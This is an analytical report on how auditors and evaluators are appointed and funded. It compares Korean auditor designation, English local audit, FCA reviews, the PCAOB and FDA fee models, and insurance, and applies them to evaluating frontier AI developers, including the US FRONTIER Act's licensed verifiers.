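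The Korean evidence therefore fits either a modest improvement, or no improvement at most companies and a larger one at companies that had kept the same auditor for years. It gives little reason to expect improvements as large as those in Gujarat, where assigned auditors also faced frequent back-checks.

South Korea has far fewer checks of this kind. 전미옥, in *이찬진 금감원장 "회계 감리주기 단축 추진…고의 분식회계 무관용 제재*, reports that the regulator examines a listed company's accounts only about once every 20 years, compared with every three years in the United States. A company therefore has roughly a 5% chance of being examined in any one year, and an examination may still miss an auditor's leniency. The regulator now plans to examine companies much more often.

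### What happened when companies could choose again

Companies that were assigned auditors in 2020 could choose their own again in 2023. The average fee for a listed company fell from 264 million won in 2022 to 252 million in 2025, according to the regulator's figures, which 전미옥 also reports. Average audit hours fell from 2,458 to 2,348.

Audit fees and hours both fell by about 4.5%, so auditors charged roughly 107,000 won an hour in both years. Companies were therefore paying less for less work. Some of the missing hours may have been unnecessary, and *금융위, 감사시간 급감 기업 연내 점검···회계사 선발인원도 재검토* (박경보, 2026) reports that companies have also demanded lower fees because auditors now use AI. The regulator was worried enough to announce in October 2026 that it would examine the accounts of companies whose audit hours had dropped sharply.

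The head of the Korean accountants' institute, Choi Woon-yeol, thinks designation improved audits but led to excessive competition once it ended. According to 메트로신문's *최운열 "감사품질 훼손하는 과당경쟁 막아야"…회계개혁 후속과제 제시* (2026), he suggested that the regulator consider denying designated audits to firms that undercut their rivals. This could work because the regulator assigns nearly 2,000 audits a year, so firms have a reason to care about its opinion even when a company chooses its own auditor. But excluding firms for low prices could also protect the profession's fees from competition, which is in the institute's interest.

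The six-plus-three cycle has remained unchanged despite several attempts to soften it. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that the Korean Accounting Association found no difference in audit quality between six and nine years of free choice and proposed extending the period to nine, while companies wanted to abolish designation. The Financial Services Commission considered shortening the designated period to two years but left the cycle unchanged in 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery*. In November 2026, 이데일리's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* reported that regulators would review the whole system from scratch starting in 2027.

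### Late audits in English local government

The Audit Commission, a public body, once provided the auditors for England's councils, police authorities and fire services. Its own staff did about 70% of the work and private firms did the rest. Private firms took over all the work in 2012, and the government abolished the Commission in 2015. Since the 2018–19 accounts, each local body has had to appoint a firm itself or join the national scheme run by Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), a nonprofit company that appoints the auditor and sets the fees. Nearly every body has joined, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Progress update*.

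The audits soon fell behind. The NAO's *Timeliness of local auditor reporting on local government in England, 2020* (2021) found that only 57% of authorities received their 2018–19 audit opinions on time. According to the NAO's *Progress update* (2023), the figure was 9% for 2020–21, even though the government had extended the deadline, and 12% for 2021–22. It fell to 1% for 2022–23, according to the government's *Addressing the local audit backlog in England*.

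In November 2022, 14 months after the deadline, 161 of the 467 bodies in PSAA's scheme still had no audit opinion on their 2020–21 accounts, according to ICAEW's *Local audit crisis requires urgent attention warns NAO* (2023). The backlog of unaudited accounts peaked at 918 sets in September 2023, nearly two for every body. Twinch, in *The precarious audit picture for local authority finances*, reports that it had fallen only to 771 by the end of that year.

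The government then set a series of final deadlines, called backstops, beginning in December 2024. An auditor that can't finish by the backstop issues a disclaimer, stating that it was unable to form an opinion. This removes the accounts from the backlog, even though nobody has properly audited them. PSAA's *Audit Contract Monitoring Report 2023/24* warns that auditors may need several years after a disclaimer before they can give a clean opinion, because each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing balances.

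### Was central appointment to blame?

Central appointment is unlikely to have caused the backlog by itself, because the Audit Commission also appointed auditors centrally for decades without a comparable backlog. Comparing PSAA's clients with the bodies that chose their own auditors is not very informative, because so few bodies did so.

Low fees are a more convincing explanation. The Audit Commission cut fees by up to 40% in 2012, when it moved its own staff's work to private firms, and PSAA cut them by about another 23% for 2018–19. Audits for that year were often late, before the pandemic began. After its next tender, in 2022, PSAA told local bodies to expect their total fees to rise by about 150%. Deloitte and BDO, which had both worked under the previous contracts, were not among the six firms that won new ones.

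A rise that large suggests the old fees had fallen far below what firms would accept. It doesn't prove that low fees caused the delays, since the few firms still willing to do the work in 2022 could also ask for more. Audit firms were under pressure to gather more evidence after failures in company audits, few accountants specialized in council accounts, and the pandemic disrupted the audits that followed. Higher fees would have helped firms hire and train people, but that would have taken time.

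The loss of the Audit Commission's own staff may have mattered as much as the fees. Audit Reform Lab's *Administrative Paralysis* argues that abolishing the Commission removed public capacity and made it harder to coordinate a response when the system came under stress. It recommends returning part of the work to public auditors, in a 70/30 split. A body with its own auditors can send them where a private firm has fallen behind, while PSAA could only manage its contracts. But public auditors would also have needed competitive pay and faced the same stricter standards.

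The most likely explanation is that low fees and too few auditors left the system fragile, and that extra work and the pandemic then overwhelmed it. Central appointment spread the damage because PSAA set fees too low for almost every council in England, whereas a single council that pays too little affects only its own audit.

The government published plans in April 2025 for a Local Audit Office, which would coordinate the system, manage the contracts, set the audit code, oversee quality and report on the health of local audit. Several organizations had shared these jobs, so none had full responsibility when audits began to run late. A single office could see that a fee was too low for the work its code required. But it would also judge the firms it had hired, and might not want to admit that it had hired badly.

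### Reviews for the Financial Conduct Authority

When the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has concerns about a financial company, it can order a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a skilled person. The FCA always decides what the review will cover, and the company always pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* describes two ways to appoint the reviewer. Either the company proposes a firm and hires it after the FCA approves, or the FCA hires one directly from a panel, sometimes after a tender in which it considers skill, available staff, conflicts of interest and cost.

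The FCA rarely uses its power to choose the reviewer. In the year to March 2026, it ordered 31 reviews and appointed the reviewer in only five, according to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*. It ordered another eight from April to June 2026, and the companies chose the reviewer in all of them. The company under review therefore chose the reviewer, subject to a veto, in about 87% of these 39 reviews.

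A veto is weaker than independent assignment, but it still limits the company's choice. The reviewer has to satisfy both parties, because the company could stop proposing a reviewer it finds too strict and the FCA could refuse to approve one it finds too lenient. The FCA also knows what concern led it to order the review, so it is more likely than most readers to notice if the report doesn't address that concern. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how strict reviewers are under the two arrangements. Such a comparison would be hard to make, because the FCA may appoint the reviewer itself in the cases that worry it most.

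The 19 reviews completed in 2025–26 cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. Three reviews of insurance businesses cost only about £625,000 in total, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), so the other 16 must have averaged about £2.9 million. The FCA decides how much to examine but doesn't pay, so it has less reason than the company to keep a review small. However, this also means the company can't underfund the review by narrowing its scope.

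### Conditions for assigning auditors well

England and South Korea seem to have made opposite mistakes about fees. PSAA bargained on behalf of nearly every council and pushed fees down until firms struggled to do the work. In South Korea, companies lost much of their power to bargain, and nobody bargained on their behalf. It would be better to base the fee on the measured cost of a proper audit plus a modest profit, as the researchers did in Gujarat, and to raise it when new standards require more work. To do this, an appointing body would need reliable records of auditors' hours, and those hours would have to reflect real work.

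An appointing body also needs firms willing to accept its assignments. The Korean designations were shared among 51 audit firms in 2025, so the regulator had far more choice than PSAA, which had six, and could drop a firm without leaving hundreds of clients unaudited. If a field is too small for that, the appointing body can employ some evaluators itself, as the Audit Commission did, or pay to train new ones. Both take years, so they have to be funded before assignments begin.

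Matching auditors to clients by skill matters more when the clients are complicated. A random draw was good enough in Gujarat because most auditors could sample waste water from a textile factory, but few firms can audit a shipbuilder. South Korea sorts audit firms into four groups, mainly by the number of accountants they employ and their ability to pay damages, and has reserved large listed companies for the top group. Size is an imperfect measure of skill, since Anjin, which missed the Daewoo fraud, belongs to the top group.

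*A Study on Auditor Designation System* reports that the top group of firms received 34.6% of designations in 2020. By 2025 its share was 53%. 성진우 (2026) reports in *우수 회계법인에 상위 상장사 감사 허용⋯규정변경 예고* that a draft rule from July 2026 would let some second-tier firms with high quality scores audit large companies. A firm would qualify by scoring at least 95% of the top group's average or by ranking in the top fifth of its own group. The regulator also plans to give better firms more designations, according to 아시아투데이's *금감원, 회계법인 ‘저가 수임’ 경고…감사시간 줄면 즉시 감리*. Designated auditors would then have a reason to do good work even though they don't compete for clients, if the scores measure quality and not just paperwork.

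The Korean regulator makes too many designations to study each one closely, so it relies heavily on categories and scores. The FCA directly appoints few enough reviewers to compare the candidates for each job and check them for conflicts of interest. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a public body could choose their evaluators as the FCA does, but its staff would have to know enough about AI to tell a good proposal from a bad one.

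## Payment through levies, public budgets or insurers

South Korea and England changed who chooses auditors but left the auditors' clients to pay them. Other reforms change the source of the money instead. Levies, public budgets, donations and liability insurance could each free an evaluator from relying on fees from the developer it is judging, but they often leave the developer to choose the evaluator.

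### The levy behind American audit inspections

The PCAOB, which inspects American audit firms, gets most of its money from a legally required fee on the companies those firms audit. According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the fee generally applies to companies worth more than $75 million on the stock market, investment companies worth more than $500 million, and larger brokers and dealers.

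The PCAOB first draws up a budget. The SEC has to approve it, along with the total fee, which can't exceed the expenses the PCAOB is allowed to recover, as SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) explains. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), then divides the companies' share of the total by market value:

company's fee = total due from companies × (company's market value ÷ market value of all the companies charged)

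The fee for 2026 was $306.0 million, of which listed companies owed $280.3 million, according to SEC (2026). A company with 1% of their combined market value would therefore owe about $2.8 million, regardless of how its auditor did in the latest inspection.

This money pays only for the inspectors, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. An AI levy could likewise fund back-checks of evaluators' work while developers kept choosing their evaluators. Lenient evaluations would be more likely to be caught, but a developer could still drop a strict evaluator.

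The levy also gives the SEC a lot of power over the PCAOB. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax" on companies and brokers, and the 2026 fee was 18.4% lower than the year before. No single company can cut the PCAOB's income, but companies can lobby together for a smaller levy, which the SEC can grant.

### Drug companies and the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug can go on sale. In 1992, Congress allowed it to start charging drug companies because a shortage of staff was delaying approvals. A company pays once when it applies and then every year for each approved product. For the 2027 fiscal year, an application with clinical data costs $4,600,753 and the yearly charge is $416,857 per product, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

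A formula in the law sets the FDA's annual target for prescription drug user fees. The agency starts from the previous year's base and adjusts it for inflation, workload, new staff and reserves, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The target for 2025 was $1.479 billion, with 80% to come from the yearly charges and 20% from applications.

This arrangement gives a single company little financial power over its reviewers. The company pays the application fee on submission, whether or not the FDA approves the drug. Approving more drugs would bring the FDA little extra money, because the agency sets its fee rates to reach a fixed total. The FDA pools the fees and describes them as "not a fee for service". A company that dislikes the FDA's decision can't ask another American agency for approval.

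The industry as a whole has more bargaining power. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and drug companies negotiate the fees and performance measures, according to The Conversation's *Why is the FDA funded in part by the companies it regulates?*. The FDA then writes a "commitment letter" listing what it plans to do in exchange for the money, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

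The share of the FDA's drug review costs covered by company fees rose from 35% to 71% over about two decades, according to *FDA Depends on Industry Funding; Money Comes with Strings Attached*, an article by POGO, a watchdog group critical of the fees. By 2025 it was 77%. The agency can't easily let negotiations over the fees fail when they fund three-quarters of this work.

Congress tried to stop fees from completely replacing public money. The FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug reviews. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million.

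Fees didn't protect the FDA as a whole from politics. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that supports the fees, reports that the Trump administration eliminated 3,500 FDA positions, nearly 20% of the workforce. But staff time on drug reviews at the agency's main drug centre fell by only about 1% in fiscal year 2025, so the fees may have given reviewers some protection.

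### Does dependence on fees affect drug reviews?

Reviews became faster after the fees began, but researchers disagree about why. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies. In one of them, from 2003, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that approval times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 extra staff. They concluded that the number of staff mattered, not the source of their pay. A year later, Mary Olson found that the fees had cut average review times by 34% beyond what extra resources could explain.

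If Carpenter is right, taxpayer funding could have sped up reviews just as much, but on Olson's account something about the fee system besides the money changed how the FDA worked. Olson also found that a company's characteristics, such as its research spending, made less difference to review times once the fees began. One would expect this from pooled fees, which give the FDA no reason to favour one payer over another, though they may give it a reason to please all of them.

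Ten of the 15 studies used review speed as a main outcome, but a faster review isn't necessarily a worse one. The evidence on safety is more worrying but harder to interpret. Insurance Journal's *Riskier Drugs Tied to Faster U.S. Approval, Industry Financing* (2008) describes a New England Journal of Medicine study that linked faster approval to later safety problems. Market withdrawals were 5.5 times more common, and the most serious kind of warning was 4.4 times more likely. Wolfe (2014), in *Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?*, discusses a later study that also found more warnings and safety withdrawals after the 1992 law.

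These studies can't easily separate the effect of the money from the effect of the performance goals that came with it, which required faster reviews. An FDA funded entirely by taxpayers might have made the same mistakes under the same goals.

The industry's priorities seem to have influenced how the FDA spent its resources. The National Academies found that the staff added under the fee system had largely gone into shortening reviews, while the FDA remained short of resources for detecting the risks of new drugs. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) found that the fee system had reduced the share of funds available for the agency's other activities.

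An AI levy could have the same weakness if developers negotiated both the size of the levy and the evaluators' deadlines. Developers could then rush every evaluation without influencing any particular finding.

### A common fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 that leading AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The proposal goes further than the PCAOB's levy, under which audited companies still choose their own auditors.

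Each company would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie put the leading companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with the average audit fees of the large American companies in the S&P 500. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring together its founding members to provide the initial funding, and donors could add more.

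An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would decide who qualifies as an assessor, based on red-teaming experience and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliate would face penalties. Assessors that work with a single company would have to stop working with it after a set period.

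Linking contributions to capital spending lets the fund grow with the industry. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million. But capital spending is a poor measure of how much evaluation a developer needs. A developer that rents computing power can train a very capable model without building data centres, so it might pay much less than a company that owns them. Basing contributions on all spending on computing power, rented or owned, would mostly solve this.

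A more serious weakness is that, under the plan, companies pool money voluntarily. A developer that disliked the fund's assessors could stop contributing, or keep contributing and refuse them access. With only a few contributors, the fund could lose a large share of its budget if one left. If the law made both payment and access compulsory, a developer could no longer punish the fund in these ways.

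The nonprofit's managers would also need protection from the fund's contributors. If the Frontier Model Forum could replace those managers, developers would still have some control over who evaluated them, even though they no longer signed the evaluators' contracts.

### Government institutes as evaluators

Governments can also employ evaluators themselves, as they do at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Public money funds both institutes, so they do not depend on developers' fees, but they still need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

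In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine audit systems, mostly American, to work out which tests governments should do themselves. The systems covered industries ranging from aviation and nuclear power to accounting and radio equipment. Public bodies did more of the work where harm to outsiders could be severe, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to check and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market, since there were fewer audits to do. In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises them.

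Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies take part directly in tests that need access to a model's inner workings or to sensitive information, especially where national security is at stake. Private evaluators, under public supervision, could do most governance and security audits, as well as tests that need only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. Governments could also appoint private specialists to the sensitive work. Taxpayers and industry fees could both fund the system, so a government wouldn't have to pay for every test it controlled.

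They estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of staff. They reached this figure by scaling the number of public staff in other industries to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion.

| Area | Public staff in the US | Equivalent for a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
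| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

These are rough estimates, and the one for accounting is misleading because it counts two SEC employees who deal with the PCAOB's board and budget but leaves out the PCAOB's own staff. That staff numbered 864 at the end of 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Including them would raise the equivalent for a $25 billion industry to about 150, so supervising private auditors can also take a lot of people.

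The comparison also shows who does the testing in each industry, but not how well they do it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that an auditing system works better when its auditors suit the risks. They rate the potential harm to outsiders from securities as low, although inflated credit ratings helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Some industries may rely on private auditors because of lobbying or habit, so copying those industries could repeat their mistakes.

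Another reason for governments to test for the most sensitive dangers themselves is that they already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. They can also compare a model's answers with classified knowledge about weapons that they wouldn't give to a private firm.

### Political pressure and public pay

A government evaluator may have to please ministers, even though it doesn't have to please developers. A government that sees its country's AI companies as important to national power may not want the evaluator to delay their products, and may welcome unfavourable findings about a foreign rival. It can cut the evaluator's budget or replace its leaders. Fixed terms for those leaders and a budget set several years ahead would help, though a determined government could change both.

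Pay is also a problem for public evaluators. Stein and colleagues use 2024 figures in which a deep-learning engineer typically earns $150,000 to $182,000, more than specialists in any of the other industries they studied. The PCAOB, which is funded by a levy, has personnel costs of more than $300,000 per employee for 2026. This suggests that a levy could help a public evaluator compete for staff, but politicians may object to the salaries. The PCAOB's 2026 budget cut its chair's pay by 52% and other board members' pay by 42%.

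Governments can also pay for evaluation without doing all of it. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe how a government can develop tests with contractors or give outside groups grants to develop them. Once a good test exists, several evaluators can use it, including some that couldn't have afforded to create it.

### Evaluators funded by donors

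Donations let an evaluator refuse developers' money, as METR does. They can also arrive sooner than funding that requires new legislation, and they can pay for work that no client would order, such as testing a model without its developer's invitation.

But many donors give because they think AI is dangerous, and an evaluator that depends on them may worry that it will lose its next grant if it publishes a reassuring report. This pressure would make reports too harsh, whereas the usual fear is that they will be too lenient. Nobody seems to have measured the effect, but the field has so few large donors that a disappointed one would be hard to replace.

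Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient". An evaluator can't safely hire permanent staff if it doesn't know whether a grant will continue, and if a team breaks up, the evaluator loses that team's knowledge of a developer's systems. An endowment would solve this, but if a fund can safely spend 4% of its value each year, an evaluator would need $250 million to spend $10 million a year indefinitely.

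Philanthropy is probably most useful for developing new tests, training evaluators and paying for occasional checks on other evaluators' work. It is a weak basis for legally required evaluations, because donors can stop funding them at any time and cannot force a developer to give evaluators access.

### Insurers with their own money at stake

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that governments require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would pay, up to the policy limit, when a developer is liable for harm its system causes, so it would want an accurate evaluation. It could evaluate the system itself or hire an outside evaluator, and it could make coverage depend on the developer fixing any problems.

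Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, bases much of his case on Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests and certifies electrical goods. Supporters of private verifiers often cite UL as proof that a private certifier can work. Weil replies that fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, backed UL when it began in 1894. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but he thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they prefer products with a trustworthy mark. AI can harm people who never bought or used it, so its customers have less reason to insist on strict tests.

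His other example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars' safety, including how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Car insurers fund it because they pay when their customers injure someone. This example is closer to AI because pedestrians have no say in which cars drivers buy. But anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, while testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission. An insurer could demand access as a condition of coverage, and if insurance were compulsory, the developer couldn't refuse every insurer's conditions.

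An insurer loses money whenever it pays a claim, even if nobody examines how it judged the risk, whereas an evaluator is worse off only if someone discovers that it was lenient.

The developer would still choose its insurer. Suppose three insurers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same risk. The lowest price will tend to come from the one that underestimated the risk most, much as the best of three ratings tends to be too generous. Weil points out that an insurer that charges too little has to pay the resulting claims. This check works well for common accidents, but an insurer that underestimates the risk of a rare one could make money for years before finding out.

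### Missing loss data and uninsurable disasters

Insurers usually set prices using past claims, and there have been few involving advanced AI. Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much loss data. They need only a price they are willing to offer, and they can charge more when a system is hard to assess, so developers would save money by being open with evaluators. Policies would usually last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would lead the insurer to reassess the risk.

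These precedents show that insurers will sell coverage without good data, but not that they price it accurately. Satellites are easier to insure than AI because a failed launch is obvious immediately and the loss is limited to roughly the cost of the satellite and rocket. Harm from an AI system may be hard to trace, and the insurer pays only if someone can show that the developer was responsible. Still, a cautious price backed by an insurer's own money may be more informative than a report from an evaluator that loses nothing if it is wrong.

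Insurance works less well for very large disasters. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays up to $1 billion, and each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that its AI causes $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected cost is only $1 million. The insurer therefore has little reason to pay for an evaluation that would detect the danger. Raising the policy limit would help, but only up to the most that insurers could pay. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and accepts that no private insurer could cover a loss of that size.

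He offers several partial answers. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. This would give developers a reason to watch one another, though a large enough disaster could still bankrupt them all. Government could cover some losses beyond what private insurers can pay, as it does for terrorism. Courts could award punitive damages after a near miss, based on the disaster that nearly happened.

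Weil also argues that the same precautions reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. Better containment of AI agents, for example, would help prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face as well as much worse ones. The argument is persuasive for security and monitoring, but less so for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because there might be no smaller insured losses beforehand to draw the insurer's attention.

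For the largest risks, Weil wants insurers to disclose their assessments and be liable for false ones, with some public oversight. This weakens one of the main attractions of his plan, that government could supervise insurers without being able to judge AI models itself. Government can check an insurer's finances without knowledge of AI, but that knowledge is needed to decide whether an assessment of a catastrophic risk was false. For those risks, government would still need its own experts or independently assigned evaluators.

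## What AI laws and bills say about choosing and paying auditors

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for AI evaluators, but most of them let developers choose and pay their own. The most detailed American bill, the FRONTIER Act, does not require an independent party to assign evaluators for its regular reviews, and the state laws don't appear to either. The main exceptions put a government in charge of the evaluation. A rival bill in Congress would make developers submit models to the National Security Agency (NSA), and the European Commission can appoint its own experts to evaluate a model.

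| Law or proposal | Who must be evaluated | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill), yearly audit | Large frontier developers | The developer | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), IVO assessment | Very large frontier developers | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Developers of the most powerful models | Nobody; the NSA does the review | Presumably the government |
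| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The developer | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | The developer, if it wants one | Not specified |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most advanced models | The developer | Presumably the developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Any general-purpose model the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission | Not specified |
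| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large online platforms and search engines | The platform | The platform |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools | The employer or the tool's vendor | The employer or vendor |

### Two kinds of review in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925 in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on those with more money, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. A very large developer would need both of these reviews:

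| | Compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Size of developer, over three years | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
| What the evaluator judges | Whether the developer followed its own safety framework | Whether the framework and protections are adequate |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
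| Conflicts barred | Financial interests in each other, and pay that depends on the result | Mostly left to later regulations |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted version | The developer and the Under Secretary at the same time; the public gets a redacted version |
| Who can discipline the evaluator | Nobody, under the audit provisions | The Under Secretary, who can revoke its licence |

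The compliance audit is close to the issuer-pays model. The ban on pay that depends on the result would stop a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer could still hire another auditor the next year. The audit provisions don't require auditor rotation or a cooling-off period, and they don't ban auditors from selling the developer other services. They also don't define "financial interest". The ban on financial interests would clearly stop a developer from owning part of its auditor, but it might not cover a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

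Auditors would get better access to staff, systems and unredacted documents than most AI evaluators have now. In return, the developer could forbid them to copy documents, restrict their note-taking and make them work on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but a lack of notes would make it harder for an auditor to defend a critical finding and for a later reviewer to check a favourable one.

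The bill is also unclear about whether the government would see the full audit report. One provision gives the Under Secretary and the Attorney General access to a redacted copy. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. Congress would need to say which applies, because an official can't judge whether a redaction hid a serious failure without reading the redacted passage.

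### How the licensed verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act gives independent verification organizations (IVOs) a larger job and much more supervision:

1. An organization applies for a licence with a plan that describes its tests, methods, staff and subcontractors. It must show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer retains a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The assessment covers models the developer uses only internally as well as those it releases.
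3. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will fix. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether the plan is good enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the IVO's opinion to the government.
6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

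Sending the report to the government and the developer at the same time makes it harder for the developer to talk an IVO out of a harsh finding before the government sees it. The developer and the IVO could still discuss the findings while the IVO is writing. The report must also describe any important limits on the IVO's access.

The bill also has the Under Secretary settle disputes about redactions, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements don't seem to give that job to anyone outside the company. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction in an IVO report goes too far, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review it and can read the full report in private. The bill doesn't give the IVO a right to start this review, though the IVO could presumably raise the matter with an official.

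The bill also lets the Under Secretary order another assessment at any time as a back-check, to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. She could either make the developer obtain one or have a licensed IVO prepare one. The second option is the closest the bill comes to independent assignment, because it might allow her to use a different IVO from the one the developer hired. But the bill isn't clear about whether she can choose the IVO or who would pay it. It also doesn't require her to order any repeat assessments, so an overworked office might never do so.

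The bill's IVO provisions don't stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a bad report. The government would know about the change, since each report identifies the IVO, but it might not know the reason. The Under Secretary could perhaps discourage this through the conflict-of-interest rules, for example by requiring long appointments. She probably couldn't choose the IVOs herself, because the bill requires the developer to hire the IVO.

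### Losing a licence without being sued

An IVO that is lenient mainly risks losing its licence. The FRONTIER Act requires regulations under which the Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence for reasons including a misleading plan, lost independence or outdated methods. The IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make.

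That exception gives IVOs a good reason to put bad news in writing. It might also encourage them to recommend far more fixes than necessary so that they are protected if anything goes wrong.

The bill would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. People who were seriously injured, or representatives of people injured or killed, could sue only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal duties and the regulations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Property damage alone would not be enough for a claim.

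There is a reasonable case for some immunity, because a nonprofit with 50 staff could not pay for a disaster that caused $1 billion in damage, and few organizations might apply for a licence without protection. But immunity lowers L, the loss from exposure in the honesty condition, and the bill's other penalties don't make up for the reduction. The bill forbids IVOs to lie knowingly in their reports, but the fines in its IVO provisions apply only to developers. A cap on liability would have kept more of the deterrent while limiting the risk to small organizations.

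The small number of clients further weakens the threat of losing a licence. Suppose six developers qualify as very large and three IVOs share them equally. The earlier licensing example then implies that an IVO with no other business has reason to be honest only if being lenient gives it more than a 15% chance of losing its licence.

The standard an IVO applies would make leniency hard to prove. Protections are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Two honest IVOs could disagree about a model's benefits as well as its dangers. An IVO that wanted to please a developer could therefore raise its estimate of the benefits without changing any test results.

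### A yearly look at the market

The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. The GAO would also recommend changes to protect that independence. While preparing these reports, it could find out whether developers drop IVOs that criticize them, which nobody can currently measure for AI evaluators.

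Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, probably before any developer had to have an IVO. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Once she licensed the first IVO able to take on a client, very large developers would have up to a year to get one. Early reports would therefore mostly cover applicants and staff shortages.

The GAO would have to look for obstacles to a "competitive and robust" market. Since competition seems to have lowered standards among credit rating agencies, a useful report would assess the number of IVOs separately from the quality of their work.

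As written, the bill would charge large developers a small levy, which would cover only the cost of a register of their names and owners. Congress could use a similar charge to fund repeat assessments.

An IVO's findings would have the greatest effect in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. For lesser problems, the bill leaves many details of compulsory fixes to later regulations. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early. Fathom seems right, since many factories in Gujarat did little in response to accurate reports when the penalties for modest violations were weak.

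### Where the bill stands

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought related AI bills could be combined in time for a December vote (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

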